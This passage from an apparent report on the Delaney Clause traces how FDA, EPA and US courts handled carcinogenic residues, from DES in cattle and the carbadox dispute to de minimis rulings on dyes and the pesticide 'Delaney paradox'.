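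The Commissioner removed that obstacle on 29 June 1979 by revoking the approved method the same day he withdrew the drug. He reasoned that the DES proviso applies only if FDA can find that an approved method will detect no residue. Without an approved method, FDA cannot make that finding, so the proviso does not apply and the Delaney Clause bans the drug.

The manufacturers called this a repeal of the proviso by administrative order. They read the exception as protecting a drug until somebody detected a residue with an approved test. FDA responded by citing Flemming's letter, which made industry responsible for supplying an adequate test, and Harris's insistence on a positive finding. FDA had the stronger argument. If the exception survived without any test, the drugs that were hardest to detect would be the safest from a ban, and a company would gain nothing by developing a better method.

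But this reading also gave FDA great power, because the agency decided which tests were adequate. The companies offered a replacement test combining gas chromatography with mass spectrometry. The Commissioner agreed that it was accurate, dependable and practical but rejected it, chiefly because it could reliably measure DES only down to 2 ppb and nobody had shown that smaller residues were safe. Nobody knew enough about the substances that cattle make from DES to say which of them a test should measure, either.

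FDA scientists had calculated that 1 ppt of DES in the diet would carry a cancer risk of one in a million. The Commissioner knew of no test that could measure such a small amount, and he considered even that figure too lenient because it left out those other substances. The companies reminded him of the promise that the search would not go on forever. He replied that he was applying a "rule of reason", under which a test must be sensitive enough to protect the public from cancer.

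Requiring a test that can detect every unsafe amount differs from requiring the best instrument available, because the search for more sensitive tests would end once one met that standard. But FDA had no figure for the largest safe amount of DES, so a company could not know how sensitive its test had to be.

FDA's staff had proposed another way to apply the Delaney Clause with the old method still in place. They argued that the method's 2 ppb limit should work as a tolerance, so that a residue above 2 ppb would count against the drug whichever test found it. The tracer residues, all well below 2 ppb, would not have counted. Like the numerical pesticide limits of 1966, this approach would have let FDA use faster and more reliable instruments without making the rule stricter each time they improved. The Commissioner did not rule on the proposal.

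### Were the residues harmful?

The Commissioner also withdrew DES under the general safety clause, which required him to address harm. Before the hearing, the manufacturers had argued that the tracer studies had not measured DES. Hess & Clark, which had supplied the labelled implants, claimed that an impurity called "pseudo-DES" had caused the residues. Further analysis showed that at least part of the residue was DES or a compound that breaks down into it, and one of the companies' witnesses conceded that pseudo-DES could not account for all of the residue.

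Another of their witnesses recalculated the amounts of DES in the livers of two steers killed at 120 days. He got 0.035 ppb for the steer with one implant and 0.120 ppb for the steer with two, but called the data marginal. In the second liver, the portion the analyst identified as pure DES gave only about two counts a minute above background radiation. The analyst had reduced the error by counting for a long time, and the Commissioner accepted his results.

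The evidence on cancer came mainly from a mouse study that Gass and colleagues published in 1964. They fed three kinds of mice DES at seven concentrations from 6.25 to 1,000 ppb and gave control groups none. The study ended after 85 weeks, when a fire destroyed the surviving animals. The most sensitive mice were females of a strain prone to breast cancer:

| DES in feed | Females with mammary tumours |
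|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| 6.25 ppb | 48.2% |
| 12.5 ppb | 43.3% |
| 25 ppb | 43.3% |

Only the result at 6.25 ppb was statistically significant on its own. From 50 ppb upward, tumours became more common as the dose rose, and nobody at the hearing seriously disputed that DES caused them.

The companies' witnesses treated the result at 6.25 ppb as a fluke. One left out the two lowest doses, fitted a line to the higher ones and concluded that doses of 12.5 ppb or less had no effect. Another wanted to exclude every mouse lost in the fire. FDA's statisticians replied that a single curve fitted the results at all seven doses, and that the three lowest-dose groups combined had significantly more tumours than the controls. But they had used a curve in which every dose has some effect, so its good fit could not prove that no dose was safe.

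The Commissioner relied on the tumours at 50 ppb and above, rather than the low-dose results, and on expert testimony that routine animal studies cannot establish a safe dose of a carcinogen. If a chemical gives cancer to one person in 10,000, a study of 100 or even 1,000 mice at the same dose will probably miss the effect. An animal study therefore has a detection limit too, and finding no extra tumours shows only that the risk is below that limit.

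The statistics support the Commissioner here, but his position set a standard that manufacturers could hardly meet with any feasible number of mice. One of their witnesses reported preliminary results from a newer FDA study, in which mice fed 10 ppb had fewer mammary tumours than the controls. The Commissioner answered that even if the report was correct, he would have to attribute the result to the study's lack of sensitivity.

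The manufacturers' best argument was that people already have estrogens in their bodies. They said estrogens cause cancer only above normal levels, and a few parts per billion of DES in meat would not raise the total that far. FDA replied that DES differs chemically from natural estrogens. The body turns DES into substances that it does not make from natural estrogens, and there was some evidence that DES can damage DNA. A protein in human blood also binds the main natural estrogen strongly, which helps keep it out of cells, but the protein does not bind DES. DES was also about ten times as potent when taken by mouth.

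FDA admitted that some of this evidence was weak. It had no figures on how much the blood protein mattered, and it called the DNA studies ambiguous. These differences were reason enough to doubt that the two hormones carry the same risk, but they did not show that traces of DES cause cancer. Because the companies had to prove safety, this doubt counted against them.

Doctors had prescribed DES to prevent miscarriages, so there was also evidence from humans. Arthur Herbst kept a registry of a rare genital cancer in young women, and the mothers of 154 of the 302 patients had taken the drug (Federal Register, 1979). The lowest dose he identified was 1.5 milligrams a day. Two of the companies' experts scaled the risk down from that dose to the amounts in meat. They assumed that a pregnant woman ate beef six days a week and liver on the seventh, with 2 ppb of DES in the liver, and estimated one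 extra cancer in the United States every eight years.

FDA rejected the estimate for good reasons, though it had no alternative estimate. The rejected estimate covered only one kind of cancer, and only in women exposed before birth, whereas people eat meat all their lives. Herbst's data also did not show that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, and he opposed such calculations.

Its scientists associated 1 ppt of DES in the diet with a one-in-a-million risk. Someone who ate 170 grams of liver containing 0.12 ppb of DES every week, along with 10 kilograms of other food free of the drug, would average about 2 ppt. By this rough calculation, regular liver eaters were near the scientists' level, and most other people were probably below it. USDA's inspectors confirmed larger residues, of 2 ppb or more, in some livers. Many of those cases probably involved growers who had ignored the label,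 although the Commissioner found the record too unclear to settle the point.

In 1973 FDA saw no reason to believe that implants were a hazard, but in 1979 it attributed "a significant (though unquantifiable) number" of American cancers to the use of DES in livestock. The Gass study cannot explain the change, because FDA had known of the study since 1971. The evidence from the hearing supports the narrower finding that nobody had shown the residues to be safe, which was enough under the general safety clause, but not a claim about how many people the drug had made ill.

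The Commissioner also declined to weigh cheaper meat against a risk of cancer, despite what the court had written in 1974. He considered this a value judgment for Congress to make, and he believed Congress had already decided that no economic benefit could justify such a risk.

The manufacturers went back to the appeals court, which upheld the withdrawal in *Rhone-Poulenc v. FDA* (1980). DES was then illegal in cattle and sheep, but the proviso still applied to other carcinogenic drugs. Their makers still needed to know how sensitive a test had to be. FDA had proposed a formula for "no residue" in March 1979, and the Justice Department was still interpreting the phrase in 1995.

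## How FDA defines "no residue" for carcinogenic animal drugs

The makers of DES never learned how sensitive their test had to be. FDA had been working on a general way to decide this since 1973, when it first proposed what it now calls the sensitivity-of-method procedure. Under this procedure, FDA calculates how much of a carcinogen people could eat without a significant increase in their risk of cancer, and the drug's maker must supply a test that can detect that amount. The required sensitivity therefore depends on the cancer risk rather than on what laboratories can detect, and a test that meets the requirement is acceptable even if a more sensitive one exists.

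FDA initially took a different position in its 1977 rule, which generally favoured the best available method, so a drug could pass one year and fail a few years later because someone had built a better instrument. The agency published new proposals in 1979 and 1985 and a final rule on 31 December 1987.

Because FDA could not rule out traces, the 1987 rule defined "no residue" by risk. A residue counted as none if it would add at most one in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. Risk now determined both how sensitive the test had to be and how much detectable residue was allowed. FDA later had to stop using risk to allow detectable residue.

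### From the feeding study to the pig's liver

*Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sections 500.80 to 500.92) sets out the current procedure. FDA first decides whether a company must run long-term cancer studies on its drug and on the substances that animals' bodies make from it. If the studies do not show that any of these causes cancer, the remaining steps do not apply.

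If a substance does cause cancer, FDA calculates the concentration in the test animals' whole diet that would give them a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in a million. No feeding study is large enough to measure a risk that small, so statisticians extend a curve downwards from the doses that produced tumours. Suppose that 6,100 ppb in the diet gave cancer to at most one extra animal in ten. A straight line from that point to zero would reach one in a million at 0.061 ppb. FDA does this for each carcinogenic substance and takes the lowest result, which it calls So. It assumes that the same concentration in the human diet carries no significant risk.

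People eat other things besides meat, so a single tissue can contain more than So. FDA calls the permitted concentration in a tissue Sm:

Sm = So × (all food eaten in a day ÷ amount of that tissue eaten in a day)

The 0.061 ppb figure is the actual So for carbadox, a drug for pigs. FDA (2023) gave the Sm values below in its order on the drug. They assume that a person eats 1,500 grams of food a day, including the portions in the second column.

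| Tissue | Daily portion | Multiplier | Sm for carbadox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 300 g | 5 | 0.305 ppb |
| Liver | 100 g | 15 | 0.915 ppb |
| Kidney | 50 g | 30 | 1.830 ppb |
| Fat | 50 g | 30 | 1.830 ppb |

Each portion contains about 92 nanograms of residue, the whole daily allowance. Someone who ate full portions of muscle and liver on the same day, both at their limits, would take in twice that. The tissues rarely reach their limits together, because residues leave some tissues faster than others.

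A drug's residue is usually a mixture. A pig's body breaks a drug down into several compounds, some of which nobody has identified. FDA counts all of them as carcinogenic except those it has specifically judged harmless, and it calls the total the residue of carcinogenic concern. Because inspectors cannot measure every compound in every carcass, they test for a marker residue, one compound whose concentration has a known relationship to the total.

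To find that relationship, the company measures how the total falls in each edible tissue after the last dose, and measures possible markers at the same time. FDA then chooses a marker, which doesn't have to be dangerous itself, and a target tissue for inspectors to test. Rm is the concentration of the marker in the target tissue when the total has fallen to Sm. If the target tissue is the liver, for instance, and it contains no more than Rm of the marker, inspectors can conclude that every other edible tissue is within its own limit too.

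The company's test must have a detection limit no higher than Rm. FDA defines the detection limit here as the lowest concentration that the approved method can confirm, so the test must identify the marker as well as register a signal. Finally, FDA sets a withdrawal period between the last dose and slaughter, which must be long enough for the marker to fall below the detection limit.

To continue the example, suppose that desoxycarbadox (DCBX), a carcinogen that pigs make from carbadox, is the only residue of concern and is also the marker. Rm in liver then equals Sm, 0.915 ppb. An expert for Phibro Animal Health, the company that sells carbadox, estimated that DCBX falls to this level about 23 days after the last dose. A test used by the Canadian Food Inspection Agency can detect 0.015 ppb, so it is 61 times as sensitive as it needs to be. The expert estimated that DCBX takes 75 days to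 fall to that level, so the withdrawal period would have to be at least that long for the test to find no residue. FDA does not accept that DCBX is the only residue of concern, but the same arithmetic would apply to a drug with a single carcinogenic residue.

Under this procedure, the DES manufacturers' replacement test was far from acceptable. FDA's scientists had calculated 1 ppt for the whole diet, which the multiplier for liver converts to a limit of 15 ppt. The replacement test could measure only down to 2,000 ppt.

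### The Justice Department's three answers

In December 1994 FDA and EPA asked the Justice Department whether the 1987 rule was lawful. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits, replied in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995).

Its lawyers agreed that FDA may reject a test for being too insensitive, even if this leaves a drug with no approved test and therefore illegal. The DES proviso does not oblige FDA to approve any method. The surrounding law requires companies to prove that an additive is safe, and the lawyers thought it would be odd if Congress had dropped that requirement for carcinogens without saying so. Two appeals court rulings, *Public Citizen v. Young* and *Les v. Reilly*, had stopped agencies from allowing a carcinogen because its risk was tiny. The lawyers argued that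 FDA was doing the opposite, because rejecting a test on grounds of risk leads to a ban.

The lawyers also found that FDA does not have to adopt the best available method. They acknowledged the counterargument that if a better test finds a residue and FDA keeps using the old one, it has in effect set a tolerance for a carcinogen. In 1962 Abraham Ribicoff, then the responsible Secretary, had assured Congress that no such tolerance would be granted "in any amount". But Flemming had promised in an earlier letter not to change an adequate test until there was a clear need, which makes sense only if FDA may sometimes leave a better test unused. The House also voted down Representative Sullivan's motion to strike out the proviso, even after hearing her warning about new tests.

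The lawyers relied on *Chevron* for both points. That 1984 Supreme Court decision required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled it in 2024, so a judge would now interpret the proviso independently. The judge would probably still uphold FDA's choice of methods, because the statute refers to methods "prescribed or approved by the Secretary".

The lawyers rejected the 1987 definition of "no residue". They concluded that if an approved test detects a residue, FDA may not treat it as none, however small the risk. They considered the objection that "no residue" cannot be meant literally because no chemist can prove that every molecule is gone. They replied that Congress required only that an approved test detect no residue, not proof that none exists.

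### Does the third answer change anything?

In a footnote, the Office of Legal Counsel conceded that FDA could get much the same practical result by approving a test that detects residues down to the no-significant-risk level "but no further". Smaller residues would then go undetected, and the meat would be legal, as under the 1987 definition. But the office said FDA still had to make the decision the way Congress had prescribed, even if another method led to a similar outcome.

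This is a convincing reading of the statute. Congress let the Secretary choose the test and then made the result decisive. If FDA could also decide which positive results to ignore, the words "no residue" would have very little effect. Flemming told Congress in 1960 that nobody knew how to set a safe dose for a carcinogen, yet the 1987 definition looked a lot like a safe dose.

FDA's definition of "no residue" is less convincing as policy, because the agency still uses the one-in-a-million calculation to decide which tests are sensitive enough. It may allow a small amount of a carcinogen only if the test cannot detect it. Two pieces of liver with the same residue carry the same risk, yet one may be legal and the other illegal because the drugs' makers submitted different tests.

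The DCBX figures show how much this choice can matter. The first and last rows below use the estimates from Phibro's expert, and the middle row assumes that DCBX declines at a steady rate between them.

| Detection limit of the approved test | Days until DCBX in liver reaches it |
|---|---|
| 0.915 ppb, the highest allowed | 23 |
| 0.305 ppb, a third of that | 37 |
| 0.015 ppb, the Canadian test | 75 |

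Under the 1987 definition, all three tests would have allowed slaughter after 23 days. Under the Justice Department's reading, a company that submits the Canadian test has to tell farmers to wait 52 days longer than a company that submits the least sensitive acceptable test. The extra wait reduces consumers' exposure, but the size of the reduction depends on the instrument, not on any judgment about risk. A company therefore has good reason to develop a test that only just qualifies.

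Once FDA has approved such a test, the drug's maker is fairly safe from later improvements in detection methods. FDA does not have to replace the test when a better one appears, and under the *Hess & Clark* ruling, a residue found by an unapproved method does not trigger the automatic ban. The meaning of "no residue" for each drug therefore stays the same until FDA changes the approved test.

### The 2002 amendment

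FDA took seven years to bring its rule into line. FDA's *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002), published that December, deleted the risk-based definition. To win approval, a company now has to show that its approved test detects no marker residue after the withdrawal period ends. FDA kept the one-in-a-million calculation only as the standard for deciding whether a test is sensitive enough.

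FDA also explained that a test must be able to measure the marker reliably at Rm, not merely detect it. This makes the Justice Department's footnote harder to put into practice. In Currie's scheme, the quantitation limit is about three times the detection limit. A test with a quantitation limit of 0.915 ppb could therefore detect about 0.3 ppb, so the shortest wait in the DCBX example would be closer to 37 days than to 23. The exact gap between the two limits depends on the method, and FDA let companies calculate the detection limit by any generally recognised procedure.

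FDA received no comments on its January 2002 proposal. The agency expected almost no cost, though it accepted that some withdrawal periods might become longer. One reason for the lack of interest is that, as FDA noted in the proposal, companies had sought approval for carcinogenic compounds in only a few cases since 1987, probably in part because they doubted that the public would accept them. After the amendment, section 500.88 still requires a method that monitors compliance with FDA's "operational definition of no residue", which now means a marker below the detection limit.

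### Carbadox and the wrong marker

Carbadox is an antibacterial drug that farmers mix into pig feed. FDA approved it in 1972 to make pigs grow faster and to control swine dysentery and another intestinal infection. It causes cancer in mice and rats.

In January 1998 FDA approved a new test for carbadox residues that measures quinoxaline-2-carboxylic acid (QCA) in pig liver, and allowed up to 30 ppb of it. QCA is a breakdown product of carbadox that FDA considers harmless. The agency believed that the carcinogenic residues disappeared within 72 hours of the last dose and that QCA lasted much longer, so the carcinogenic residues would be long gone by the time QCA was low. In October FDA shortened the withdrawal period from 70 days to 42, because a study had shown QCA below 30 ppb after 42 days.

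This reasoning let Pfizer, then the drug's maker, skip the central step of the procedure. FDA calculated So and Sm but never asked for data relating QCA to the carcinogenic residues, so it could not set an Rm, and the 30 ppb figure had no calculated connection to cancer risk. FDA also did not publish the method in the Federal Register, as its own rules required.

Later studies contradicted the 72-hour belief. The drug's maker supplied them for a 2003 meeting of an international expert committee on food additives, and they measured DCBX in pig tissue 15 days after the last dose, the final day of sampling. The committee recommended withdrawing the international residue limit for carbadox. The drug is now off the market in the European Union, Canada and Australia, among other places.

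In 2005 FDA told Phibro, which had taken over the drug in 2001, that QCA might not be a suitable marker and asked for data linking it to the carcinogenic residues. They discussed the problem for a decade. FDA proposed to withdraw the drug in 2016 but dropped that proposal in July 2020, deciding to revoke the approved test first. It revoked the test on 7 November 2023 and the same day proposed again to withdraw the drug, this time because no approved test existed.

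FDA's most striking evidence came from a study it already had in 1998. Pigs given radioactively labelled carbadox still had 13.3 ppb of residue 70 days after the last dose, and QCA made up 9.9% of it. If everything else counts as carcinogenic, 11.98 ppb remained, about 13 times the limit for liver, four weeks after the current withdrawal period would have ended. At the time, FDA dismissed this residue as harmless material related to QCA. The later discovery of DCBX at 15 days undermined the agency's reasons for doing so, although it added no new data for day 70.

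A more sensitive test for QCA would not have solved the problem, because a laboratory could measure QCA perfectly and still not know how much of the carcinogenic residue was in the liver.

### Phibro's defence

Phibro argued that the missing number, Rm, could be calculated. Its expert compared QCA with DCBX and got an Rm of 28.49 or 28.61 ppb, depending on the study. FDA objected that DCBX is only one part of the residue of concern and that both figures are below 30 ppb. By the expert's own calculation, liver with 29 ppb of QCA could contain too much DCBX and still be legal.

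The company reasonably replied that, by the same expert's estimate, DCBX falls to a safe level by day 23, and farmers have to wait until day 42. But an inspector testing a liver cannot tell how long ago the pig last ate the drug. A withdrawal period protects consumers only if farmers observe it, and the residue test is partly meant to catch those who don't.

The main scientific disagreement is about the unidentified residues. Phibro maintained that carbadox turns into DCBX and then into harmless QCA, and that other compounds exist "only fleetingly". A 2022 study identified eight breakdown products, including six besides DCBX and QCA. FDA noted that the study's method could not detect anything below 20 ppb, more than 20 times the limit for liver. The fact that the six compounds were not detected later is therefore not evidence that they were gone.

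FDA is right that Phibro has not shown the remaining residue to be safe, and the law puts that burden on the company. But the 11.98 ppb figure is based on the cautious assumption that every unidentified compound is as potent a carcinogen as DCBX, the most potent of the three identified. The limit for liver is also based on a person eating 100 grams of it every day for life, which few people do. The risk to most pork eaters could therefore be very small.

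Phibro also said that in more than 50 years nobody had linked carbadox to a single case of cancer in pigs or people. This proves little, because a one-in-a-million lifetime risk would cause too few cancers to pick out from all the others. If all 330 million Americans ran that risk, it would cause around 330 cancers over some 80 years, or about four a year.

Farmers and veterinarians raised a different objection, about the consequences of losing carbadox. Several comments to FDA cited a survey of veterinarians estimating that the loss would make 53.5 million healthy pigs sick each year and cost the industry $5.3 billion over a decade. Some warned that farmers would turn to antibiotics that doctors need for people. Opponents of the drug answered that the diseases are rare in American herds, that other countries manage without carbadox, and that the drug may itself spread resistance. FDA called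 all these points irrelevant to whether the test met the legal requirements. That is probably correct under the Delaney Clause, but it means the decision about the drug is made without comparing its benefits with its risks.

### The lawsuit and the position in 2026

Phibro's procedural complaint is stronger than its scientific case. The law entitles a company to an opportunity for a hearing before FDA withdraws a drug. Phibro requested a hearing after the 2016 proposal, and the director of FDA's veterinary centre recommended granting most of the request, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Phibro Animal Health Corp. v. U.S. Food and Drug Admin*. FDA held a public meeting in March 2022 where Phibro could present its case, but it never held a formal hearing with evidence before an independent decision-maker.

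In its complaint, Phibro Animal Health (2024) argued that FDA had settled the central question in advance. The proposed withdrawal rests on the lack of an approved test, and FDA had revoked that test without a hearing. FDA replied that under *Hess & Clark* it had to deal with the approved test before it could rely on the Delaney Clause. That explains why FDA acted on the test first, but not why it did so without a formal hearing. In the DES case, FDA had held a hearing before it revoked the mouse test.

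Withdrawing carbadox would also set a precedent. FDA has withdrawn carcinogenic animal drugs twice before, first DES and then the nitrofuran drugs, and both times it also relied on the general safety clause. For carbadox it relies on the Delaney Clause alone, so it does not have to produce evidence that the residues do harm.

The district court dismissed the suit as premature, without deciding who was right. The FDA Commissioner had not yet ruled on Phibro's request for a hearing on the withdrawal, and could grant one on any issue, including the test. FDA's veterinary centre had recommended in May 2024 that the Commissioner refuse the hearing and withdraw the drug. The dispute seems to have continued on appeal, judging by the title of FDA Law Blog's *From the Porcine to the Ridiculous to the Court of Appeals*.

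In November 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) wrote to the FDA Commissioner, Marty Makary, urging him to complete the withdrawal. The Federation complained that no method exists to check whether farmers are using carbadox according to its label, and that the label's withdrawal period relies on invalidated data. No final decision has come to light since, so the drug is probably still on the market in late 2026. If so, American farmers have been able to use a carcinogenic drug for nearly three years while FDA has had no approved test for its residue, even though the exception that made the drug legal requires that such a test find no residue.

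## Can a carcinogen be too small to count?

The DES proviso lets companies sell a carcinogenic livestock drug if an approved test finds no residue in the food. No such exception covers dyes, packaging and most other additives. If FDA finds that a dye causes cancer in rats, the Delaney Clause bars it in any amount. Regulators who thought this absurd for tiny risks invoked *de minimis*, a doctrine named for the Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Courts accepted the doctrine when an agency was deciding whether something counted as a food additive, but not once the agency had found that an additive causes cancer.

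### Bottles that leaked too little to measure

Monsanto made its Cycle-Safe drinks bottle from acrylonitrile copolymer, an unbreakable plastic. Some of the acrylonitrile never bonds into the plastic and can seep into the drink. In 1975 the FDA allowed up to 80 ppm of this loose acrylonitrile in the bottle wall and 300 ppb in the food. Two years later, after acrylonitrile harmed laboratory animals in tests, the FDA withdrew its approval for drinks bottles.

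At the hearing that followed, the manufacturers presented a new bottle with only 3.3 ppm of loose acrylonitrile in its wall. The available test, which could detect 10 ppb in the liquid, found none. FDA banned the bottle anyway. Bottles with more loose acrylonitrile had leaked it into the liquid, and FDA assumed that leakage fell roughly in proportion to the amount in the wall. It concluded that the new bottle must be leaking an amount too small to detect. An expert for the manufacturers suggested that this relationship might not hold at very low levels, but the Commissioner dismissed the idea as speculative.

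FDA had projected that a similar bottle would release 14 ppb after 90 days at 120°F, enough for the existing test to detect. In *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979), the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether anyone had run such an experiment. It learned that chemists could now detect 0.1 ppb, a hundred times less than at the time of the hearing. The new measurements showed that the 3.3 ppm bottle did leak in normal use, and Monsanto stopped denying it. But its expert claimed, from the same kind of data, that a bottle with less than 0.1 ppm in its wall would not leak at all.

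Better detection had supported FDA's inference about one bottle and given Monsanto an argument for another, but Monsanto's argument would be hard to prove. If leakage stayed proportional, a bottle with 0.1 ppm would release about one thirty-third as much as the 3.3 ppm bottle, or less than 0.3 ppb. Even the new test might not distinguish that amount from zero.

The court held that FDA could not call a substance a food additive merely because, in theory, a few molecules of any material will pass into whatever touches it. FDA had to be fairly confident that more than an insignificant amount would reach the food. It could base this on a sound projection from reliable data, without detecting the substance in the food. The Commissioner could also leave a substance outside the definition of "food additive" if so little reached the food that it raised no health concern. The court sent the case back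 for him to reconsider.

Under this ruling, whether a trace from packaging can be detected does not determine whether it is legal. But the judges were interpreting the definition of a food additive, and their opinion did not discuss the Delaney Clause.

### A carcinogen inside a dye

A manufactured dye usually contains traces of its raw materials, and a better instrument may detect a carcinogen among them. Under its 1982 constituents policy, FDA applies the Delaney Clause only to the additive as a whole. If the whole additive does not cause cancer in animals, FDA judges the impurity under the general safety standard, which lets it consider the size of the risk.

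In *D&C Green No. 5* (1982), FDA used this reasoning to list a dye for drugs and cosmetics. The dye contained a little p-toluidine, which causes cancer in animals, but the dye itself had not caused cancer in tests. Glenn Scott, representing himself, challenged the decision in the Sixth Circuit's *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984) and lost. The judges thought FDA had followed the plain words of the law, because nobody had found that the dye itself caused cancer.

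The weakness in this argument is that an animal study can miss a small effect, as in the DES dispute, and rats that eat the whole dye get only a tiny dose of the impurity. The D.C. Circuit later pointed out that if an impurity has no safe dose, anything containing it should be carcinogenic too. The policy is still sensible in practice because, without it, FDA might have to ban an additive each time chemists found another trace carcinogen in it, even if the recipe and the risk had not changed.

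### One in 19 billion

FDA then tried to apply the doctrine to additives that did cause cancer. In June 1985 Commissioner Frank Young told the consumer group Public Citizen that he could approve ten disputed dyes if their risks were insignificant, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA May Apply De Minimis Concept to Review Ten Color Additives*. The Cato Institute article on the Delaney Clause said this overturned more than 25 years of interpretation.

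In August 1986 FDA approved two of the dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for use in external cosmetics. It accepted that both caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists had calculated that a user's lifetime risk was at most one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19. FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and proposed one in a million as the general cut-off.

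The United States had about 240 million people at the time. If all of them had faced the highest estimated risk, Red No. 19 would have caused around 27 cancers over their lifetimes. Orange No. 17 would have had about a one in 80 chance of causing even one cancer.

Public Citizen sued FDA, and Peter Hutt, a former FDA chief counsel, represented the cosmetics industry's trade association. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit accepted the risk figures for the sake of argument and agreed that the risks were trivial. It repeated the industry's comparison with peanuts, which may lawfully contain some aflatoxin, a carcinogen produced by mould. Eating one peanut containing the permitted amount every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million risk, nine times that of Red No. 19. The court still ruled against FDA, "with some reluctance".

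### Why the judges refused

Under the dye law, a color additive that FDA finds to "induce cancer in man or animal" is unsafe, and FDA "shall not" list it. The neighbouring provision on other hazards requires FDA to consider probable exposure, cumulative effects and the difficulty of detection. Congress knew how to give the agency discretion, but for carcinogens it allowed discretion only in deciding whether a substance causes cancer.

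The history of the law supported this reading. In 1960 some scientists asked Congress to let the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare permit a minute amount of a carcinogen if experts thought it was probably harmless. The House committee rejected this proposal, which was very close to what FDA was now doing. The committee relied on Secretary Flemming's testimony that nobody could say how to establish a safe dose. He promised to ask Congress for more authority if scientists ever found a way.

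FDA and the industry replied that they were estimating a risk and calling it negligible, not claiming to have found a safe dose. They argued that Congress had not considered this approach in 1960. The court answered that if Congress had forbidden FDA to allow a dose that might be completely harmless, it could hardly have meant to allow one with a real, though small, risk.

After Public Citizen went to court, FDA also offered a new legal definition of "inducing cancer" that excluded dyes that caused cancer in laboratory animals but posed only a trivial risk to people. The judges saw this as the same argument in different words. FDA was free to use better animal tests, but not to undo the legal consequence of a positive result.

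The industry warned that advances in science would make a strict rule unworkable. Scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958, when Congress passed the first Delaney Clause. By 1978 they knew of 37, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals, and the industry's list of suspects included vitamins C and D. The ban expands both when chemists detect smaller traces of known carcinogens and when toxicologists identify new ones. The court thought the danger to ordinary food was exaggerated. The food additive law has a separate exception for substances that experts generally recognise as safe, and Congress could step in if a court ever banned a necessary nutrient.

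The judges themselves objected that the rule could make cosmetics more dangerous. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million might switch to one that was poisonous in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million. Nobody seems to have pointed this out to Congress in 1960. The court suggested that the time for Congress to reconsider "may well have arrived".

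The industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but this time the Department of Justice opposed further review in its brief, *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen* (1988). The Court declined to hear the case.

### The Delaney paradox

EPA, which had taken over pesticide limits from FDA in 1970, tried the same argument for food. The Delaney Clause did not apply to pesticides on raw crops. Under a "flow-through" rule, a residue that was legal on the crop was also legal in food made from it, as long as its concentration did not exceed the crop's limit. If processing raised it above that limit, the residue counted as a food additive and the clause applied.

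Suppose the limit for a carcinogenic pesticide on grapes is 5 ppm. Four kilograms of grapes with 2 ppm are legal and contain 8 milligrams of the pesticide. If the grapes dry into one kilogram of raisins and no pesticide is lost, the concentration rises to 8 ppm and the raisins are illegal, even though someone who eats all of them takes in the same 8 milligrams as someone who eats all the grapes.

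The National Research Council called this conflict the "Delaney paradox" in 1987. Its historical review suggests that Congress may have overlooked the conflict. The House committee's report on the 1958 bill, published on 28 July, contained no cancer clause. Representative James Delaney then persuaded the committee to add one before the debate on 13 August. FDA had preferred a flexible standard and had no reason to point out the conflict.

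In October 1988 EPA announced that it would allow residues above the raw-crop limit if they posed only a negligible risk of cancer. It kept its approvals for four pesticides it had found to be carcinogens (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) in foods including raisins, tomato products, flour and mint oil. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, the state of California, labour unions and others had petitioned against such approvals.

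The challengers won in the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992). EPA argued that Congress had not written the clause with pesticides in mind, but Delaney had proposed it partly because FDA had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food. He wanted the door to carcinogens "slammed shut and locked". EPA also relied on the National Research Council's finding that a strict rule could ban a pesticide that concentrates in processing and keep a more dangerous one that does not. The judges replied that only Congress could change the system.

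The Supreme Court let the ruling stand in 1993. An EPA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times in *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices* that the agency would begin revoking the four approvals because "we don't have much option on that". The consequences could extend beyond raisins because, according to GAO, EPA also had a policy of cancelling the raw-crop limit for any pesticide that could not get a limit for the processed food. Grape growers who did not make raisins could therefore lose a pesticide because it could not get a limit for raisins.

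### The case for a bright line

The consumer lawyer Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, denied the paradox. In his view, Congress had set one limit for each pesticide and applied it to both raw and processed food. Manufacturers of mancozeb showed that raisins could meet this limit. In 1994 EPA agreed that typical raisins, which processors wash, contained less mancozeb than unprocessed grapes, so the raisins needed no separate approval.

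Turner also thought EPA could have avoided most conflicts by raising the limit on the raw crop. He was probably right about the law, but this weakens his case for the clause. If an agency can satisfy a ban on carcinogens by allowing more of them on grapes, the ban does little to protect people who eat raisins. A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council acknowledged the problem and said that EPA's raw-crop limits were sometimes 100 times higher than actual residues.

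Turner's argument about who should decide is more persuasive. Scientists can determine whether a chemical causes cancer in animals, but they have no special authority to say how much cancer is worth accepting for a brighter lipstick. The Delaney Clause leaves the first question to scientists and the second to Congress. It also saves regulators from defending a precise risk figure that depends on uncertain assumptions, such as the one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17, which was calculated and could not be observed.

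Small risks can also add up, and Turner asked how many total cancers the law would let regulators allow for each pesticide. The D.C. Circuit had calculated that it would take more than 2,000 chemicals, each with a one-in-a-million risk, to reach a hundredth of the average male smoker's risk. That figure is reassuring about any one dye, but less so about a food supply with many chemicals whose combined effects nobody has tested.

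A zero-tolerance rule works best when the banned substance is easy to do without. Members of Congress made this point about dyes in 1960, and Delaney said dyes had no value except "so-called eye appeal". That case is harder to make for packaging or pesticides, and in the mid-1990s the government replaced the strict rule with numerical standards for both.

### New limits for packaging and pesticides

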